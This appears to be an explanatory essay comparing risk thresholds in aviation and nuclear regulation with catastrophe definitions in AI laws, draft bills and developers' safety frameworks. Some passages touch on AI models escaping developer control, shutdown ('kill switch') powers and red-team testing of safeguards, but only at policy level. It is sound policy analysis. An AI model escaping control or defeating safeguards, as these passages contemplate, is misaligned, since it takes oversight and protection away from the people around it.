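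The probabilities are harder to defend. Engineers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on a single aircraft, to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. Reactor studies have also given inconsistent results. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compared two Tennessee plants that share an owner and a reactor design. The newer plant was originally rated 13 times as likely as the older one to have an accident, but only twice as likely after recalculation. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in plants designed by General Electric had been much less reliable in use than predicted.

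Regulators reply that they do not rely on probabilities alone. Aviation rules forbid designs in which a single fault would be dangerous, and ONR uses probabilities alongside a separate engineering analysis with cautious assumptions. HSE expects analysts to test how much their assumptions affect the results, and not to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. These safeguards reduce the harm a wrong probability can do, but they don't correct it.

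Serious accidents have also been more frequent than the benchmarks suggest. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years implies about two events. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which damaged five cores. This is weak evidence that the true rate is above the benchmark, since at the benchmark rate chance alone would produce at least three accidents about a third of the time. Defenders add that Western regulators never licensed the Chernobyl design, and that operators changed their plants after each accident. But many plants' own studies estimate risks well below the benchmark, and the accident record fits those estimates less well.

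A strict requirement also fails if the analyst puts a failure in the wrong class. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had not classified the failure of the software involved as catastrophic, so the software did not have to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

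### Governments loosening the rules in 2025 and 2026

Other critics think that safety rules cost too much. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt "science-based radiation limits". The NRC has since proposed to drop the principle that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). The maximum doses would stay the same, but a "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with stricter precautions as workers' doses near the limit. The Energy Department has already stopped using the principle, and *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in August that the NRC was preparing to follow.

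ALARA rests on the assumption that any extra radiation adds some risk of cancer. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that at low doses scientists struggle to distinguish cancers caused by radiation from other cancers. NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the rule change only removes ambiguity, and the agency says its limits are already well below the levels associated with health effects.

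Suppose 1,000 workers each receive one rem a year, a fifth of the legal limit. Halving their doses would avoid 500 person-rem a year, worth $2.6 million at the NRC staff's price of $5,200 per person-rem. If the reduction cost $1 million, ALARA would give the operator a regulatory reason to make it, but the five-rem limit alone would not because the workers are already below it.

In November 2025, a British government taskforce proposed replacing the gross disproportion test with a test of what is "proportionate" (Burges Salmon, *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*). Campaign groups had complained that the taskforce's interim report gave no evidence for its claims (ONR-NGO Forum, 2025). In March 2026, the government said an expert panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability bands (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026). It also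 plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. ONR is revising its own safety principles, and the final version is expected in December 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*.

A witness told the UK Parliament that the Chancellor had written to nuclear organisations asking how they would increase their risk appetite within the law. If "proportionate" came to mean that costs should not exceed benefits, the example developer could refuse the $80 million safeguard. The upper limits rarely affect anyone, so weakening the duty below them could matter more than moving the limits.

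### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could apply the tests in the same order but with its own numbers. Its board could set a maximum frequency for attacks that kill many people, then require every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It could also copy the rule against single faults, so that no one employee, filter or stolen password could expose the public to a catastrophe. For new hazards, ONR treats existing good practice as only a starting point. It expects an operator to begin with the safest option and justify any departure from it, which an AI developer can do without a reliable estimate of the probability of harm.

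The regulators' numbers depend on conditions that AI does not meet. An airliner has a fixed design, and its manufacturer needs approval for major changes. AI developers release new models every few months and often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Aviation and nuclear engineers have decades of records on pumps, valves and sensors, while the scenario tree for the attack relied on invented figures. Accidents in the regulated industries also have physical limits. An airliner has a known number of seats, and a chemical plant has a known number of neighbours, but an AI-assisted attack could happen anywhere.

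The attack is also deliberate, and the NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. Instead, it describes the strength and equipment of an attacker that a plant must be able to resist. A developer could likewise test its safeguards against a team with stated skills and resources, which would give the board a verifiable result.

HSE considers banning an activity if no control can reduce its risk to a tolerable level, and British law has banned a few substances for this reason, including a potent carcinogen once used in industry. But HSE notes that a ban doesn't fully solve the problem when a hazard is already widespread, as with the asbestos in existing buildings, which workers have to remove before demolition. Published model weights are even harder to remove, so a developer has to apply its limit before publishing them.

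## Catastrophe thresholds in AI laws and developers' frameworks

Britain's limit for major industrial sites specifies both a number of deaths (50) and a frequency (1 in 5,000 a year). California's 2025 definition of catastrophic AI risk uses almost the same number of casualties but does not specify how likely the harm must be. Legislators elsewhere in the United States have since reused that definition. AI developers rarely state a maximum probability either, and most instead set limits on what a model can do.

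### California's definition and its successors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. In the text on CounselStack, a legal research site, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury
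- property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage. This is almost the reverse of how a corporate risk appetite counts losses. If news of an attack cut the example developer's market value by $30 billion, none of that loss would count towards California's $1 billion threshold, but all damage to strangers' property would.

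The single-incident rule also differs from a yearly dollar limit, which adds up the year's losses. If criminals used a model in 100 separate attacks that each killed 40 people and injured nobody else, 4,000 people would die without any attack reaching the threshold.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, with amendments that gave it the same definition. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American bills generally set the threshold at 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion of damage.

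Two federal proposals also use California's numbers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July. Anthropic gave congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16.

### What the threshold triggers

| Law or proposal | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer reports it within 15 days |
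| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, or reasonable belief in one | The developer reports it within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary may suspend the model |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three causes | The Commerce Department may ask a court to block the model |

California and New York laws require developers of covered models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, whether or not anyone thinks their models are dangerous. The framework must describe how the developer decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside assessors. Gluck points out that neither law requires any specific test.

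Some incidents are reportable well below 50 casualties. In California, a developer that loses control of its model must report the incident if even one person is injured. But the theft of a model's weights is reportable as a theft only if it leads to death or injury. If a thief posted the weights online, which nobody can undo, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground until someone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would make the theft itself a critical safety incident.

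The fines are too small to affect a large company's dollar limit. California can charge up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The example developer would have to commit 2,000 violations, each fined at California's maximum, to lose $2 billion. These laws work mainly by making developers publish commitments that outsiders can check.

### Severity in numbers, probability in words

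A developer reading SB 53 cannot tell whether a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of the attack is "material". One company might read the word as 1 in 100 a year and another as 1 in a million, a 10,000-fold difference, and both could publish frameworks that appear to comply.

There are sensible reasons to state a threshold in words rather than numbers. Experts disagree about the chance of an attack by a factor of 100, and a numerical limit would tempt developers to produce estimates just below it. Judges can also adapt a word such as "material" to the size of the harm. But the choice of word can change the result a great deal. An earlier version of the RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which would almost certainly have excluded the attack because a 1-in-1,000 event is not probable.

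The FRONTIER Act's main test does consider probability. It accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If the example developer's model brings the public $10 billion of benefits a year, it easily passes against the $140 million of expected harm from the attack. If the assessor also includes extinction, at $800 billion a year, the model fails because the expected harm is about 80 times the benefits. The result depends on the probability and price of extinction, which are the figures analysts know least about, and the definition lacks the separate upper limit on risk that British regulators set.

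### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if the danger came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

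To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

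Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model before having to defend the decision. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for an expedited hearing within ten days of receiving it. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time.

Critics also doubt the draft's evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and could take payment from the developers they assess. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The draft would also override parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws without letting the department set its own standards. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment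 better than the FRONTIER Act's.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wants courts to act quickly but also with protection against abuse of the power to halt a model. He compared the process to emergency orders in occupational and chemical safety. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects the comparison because those fields deal with ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. He adds that even in occupational safety, officials can obtain a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer.

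The expected harm from delaying an order depends on how likely an attack is. If a model had a 10% chance of enabling the example's attack within 30 days, each day without an order would add about $470 million in expected harm to the public, more than the developer would lose from its whole outage. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected harm would be about $4.7 million a day, and suspending a widely used model could easily cost more. Given this uncertainty, a provisional order with a quick hearing is better than a full court case beforehand, because officials can lift a mistaken suspension but can't undo a successful attack.

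Cimino defended the 50-person and $1 billion figures by saying that Anthropic took them from California law, though he accepted that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. California uses the figures to define what developers must plan for, but Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can intervene. A high threshold in a planning law mainly spares companies some paperwork, but here it would prevent officials from using blocking orders against smaller disasters. Cimino says the government would keep its national security powers and export controls. Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on state laws.

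Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, depends less on a threshold. It would require the most advanced developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. An inspector can test that ability without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But a developer that had published its model's weights could no longer shut down every copy.

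### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has no equivalent of California's 50-casualty threshold. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

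Under the code, each developer sets "acceptance criteria" for every systemic risk it identifies. The developer normally defines measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and it may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin for testing errors and later changes. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict or withdraw it if necessary.

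The code therefore links the criteria to a decision much more closely than SB 53 does. It also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation. But the developer still proposes the level of acceptable risk and can define it entirely in terms of capabilities, so the code does not guarantee a maximum probability of mass death.

European rules require developers to report much smaller harms than those in the American definition of catastrophe. Signatories to the code have ten days to report a death that involves their model, and five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of weights. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $2 billion for a company with turnover of $67 billion. A European fine could therefore use up the example developer's entire dollar limit.

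### Dollars per casualty

Each of these definitions of catastrophe includes both a number of casualties and a sum of money, and dividing the money by the casualties gives an apparent price per casualty. OpenAI's figures come from the definition of "severe harm" in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Definition | Casualties | Damage | Dollars per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
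| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |
| MIT survey's "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that the company's draft lets technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts and monetise human life". The complaint about monetising life misreads the threshold, which can be met by either the casualty figure or the damage figure alone. With a dollar value for each death, an analyst could add the two together. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) jokes that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage would apparently be fine. At $20 million a death, that incident would cost $1.98 billion, almost twice the damage threshold, but it would meet neither threshold in the draft.

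SB 53 also counts a serious injury the same as a death, which no official value of a statistical life does. The ratio of dollars to deaths in a threshold can change without anyone reconsidering what a life is worth. When the MIT researchers raised their damage threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, the implied value rose from $10,000 to $100,000 per death.

The highest ratio in the table is 1,000 times the lowest, so a board that used one as the price of a death could justify very different decisions depending on which it chose. At SB 53's ratio, the attack would cost $240 billion, and the $40 million safeguard would save $120 million a year. At OpenAI's ratio, the safeguard would save $520 million. At the MIT survey's ratio, it would save only $20.5 million, less than its cost, and the board would reject it. The spread shows that the numbers in severity scales are chosen separately,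 usually as round figures for a very bad event. A board that needs a price for a death should use an official value of a statistical life instead.

### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

Twelve AI developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. The developer describes how a model could cause serious harm, works out which ability an attacker would need from it, and tests for that ability. If the model has it, the developer must apply specified safeguards before release.

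OpenAI's 2025 framework defined two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. High capability required safeguards before release, and Critical capability also required them during development. A fully quantified risk tolerance needs both a severity and a maximum probability, but the framework put numbers only on severity.

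A developer can act before it is certain that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for dangerous weapons capabilities.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All developers scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk.

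The scores measure what developers have written, not what they do. They also depend on SaferAI's view that a tolerance should state both probability and severity, which disadvantages frameworks based on capabilities. Even so, the low scores are a problem for laws that hold developers to their own frameworks. California can fine a developer for breaking a specific promise, but if the developer wrote only that it "may consider" pausing, the state would struggle to show a breach. Fines may therefore encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks.

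xAI's August 2025 framework did contain a number. It required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Anyone can check such a figure, but it is not a probability of harm. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

### Marginal risk

Developers also judge models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. A model that repeats instructions already found in a library book adds little danger. SB 53 partly follows this approach by excluding information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

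Some developers have used their rivals as the baseline. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If the market's yearly chance of enabling the attack starts at 1 in 1,000 and each new model raises it by the 10% allowed, the chance reaches about 1 in 390 after ten releases and 1 in 92 after 25, even though every developer stayed within its allowance. Marginal risk is useful for judging what one release would change, but a limit also needs a baseline that does not move with the market.

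### From a risk limit to a capability limit

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to connect the two kinds of limit. They recommend that a company first decide what probability and severity of harm are acceptable, use that decision to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

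The example developer can do this with its scenario tree. Suppose the board sets a separate limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the attack. The tree has one attempt a year, and the steps after the model's help have chances of 25%, 20% and 10%. If h is the chance that a group gets useful help from the model, the yearly chance of the attack is

1 × h × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.005h

To meet the limit, h can be no more than 2%. A model that could help only 2% of groups would need no safeguards against this attack. If tests show that the model could help 80% of groups, its safeguards can fail for at most 2.5% of them, because 80% × 2.5% = 2%. For the same model, the tree's current figure of 20% would mean that safeguards fail for a quarter of those groups.

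Testers can check a failure rate of 2.5%. If none of 120 independent attempts to get past the safeguards succeeds, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, provided that the testers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers. To meet a limit of 1 in a million a year, the safeguards could fail at most once in 4,000 attempts, and the developer would need about 12,000 attempts without a success to be equally confident.

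This method makes a developer's reasoning easier to check. A capability threshold alone does not show why the developer chose that level instead of a more dangerous one. If the threshold is based on a risk limit, outsiders can see which assumptions the developer relied on and notice if it later relaxes its standard. The developer can also compare different dangers and spend more on the larger ones.

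The main objection is that the calculation carries over every error in the risk estimate. If there were ten attempts a year instead of one, the safeguards could be allowed to fail for only 0.25% of groups. The test result would look just as precise under either assumption. Koessler and her co-authors accept that risk estimates are too unreliable to be the direct basis for release decisions, so they rely mainly on capability thresholds. They expect risk limits to become more useful if the estimates improve.

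A capability threshold also needs regular review because a model can become more dangerous while its abilities stay the same. More groups may try to misuse the model, the materials for an attack may become easier to buy, or someone may publish a way around the safeguards. A developer should therefore recalculate the threshold when any part of the tree changes, even if it has no new model to release.

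### Who should set the level

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators should ultimately set risk limits. The example supports this view, because the developer's losses from the attack stop at $50 billion while the public's reach $140 billion. A company that sets its own limit also has a reason to choose one that its next model will meet.

Regulators know less about the models than developers do, and may set a limit that soon becomes outdated. Under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, licensed organisations would assess the largest developers, and the Commerce Department could revoke an organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete. Under Anthropic's draft federal legislation, evaluators who certify themselves would do the assessments, a court would decide on each proposed blocking order, and Congress would have to pass another law to introduce stronger standards.

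A regulator could set the greatest acceptable chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people without doing all the technical work itself. Each developer would then show how its capability tests and safeguards keep the risk below that figure, and independent assessors would check the argument. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including how they identify risk thresholds, but the bill does not require those thresholds to include a probability.
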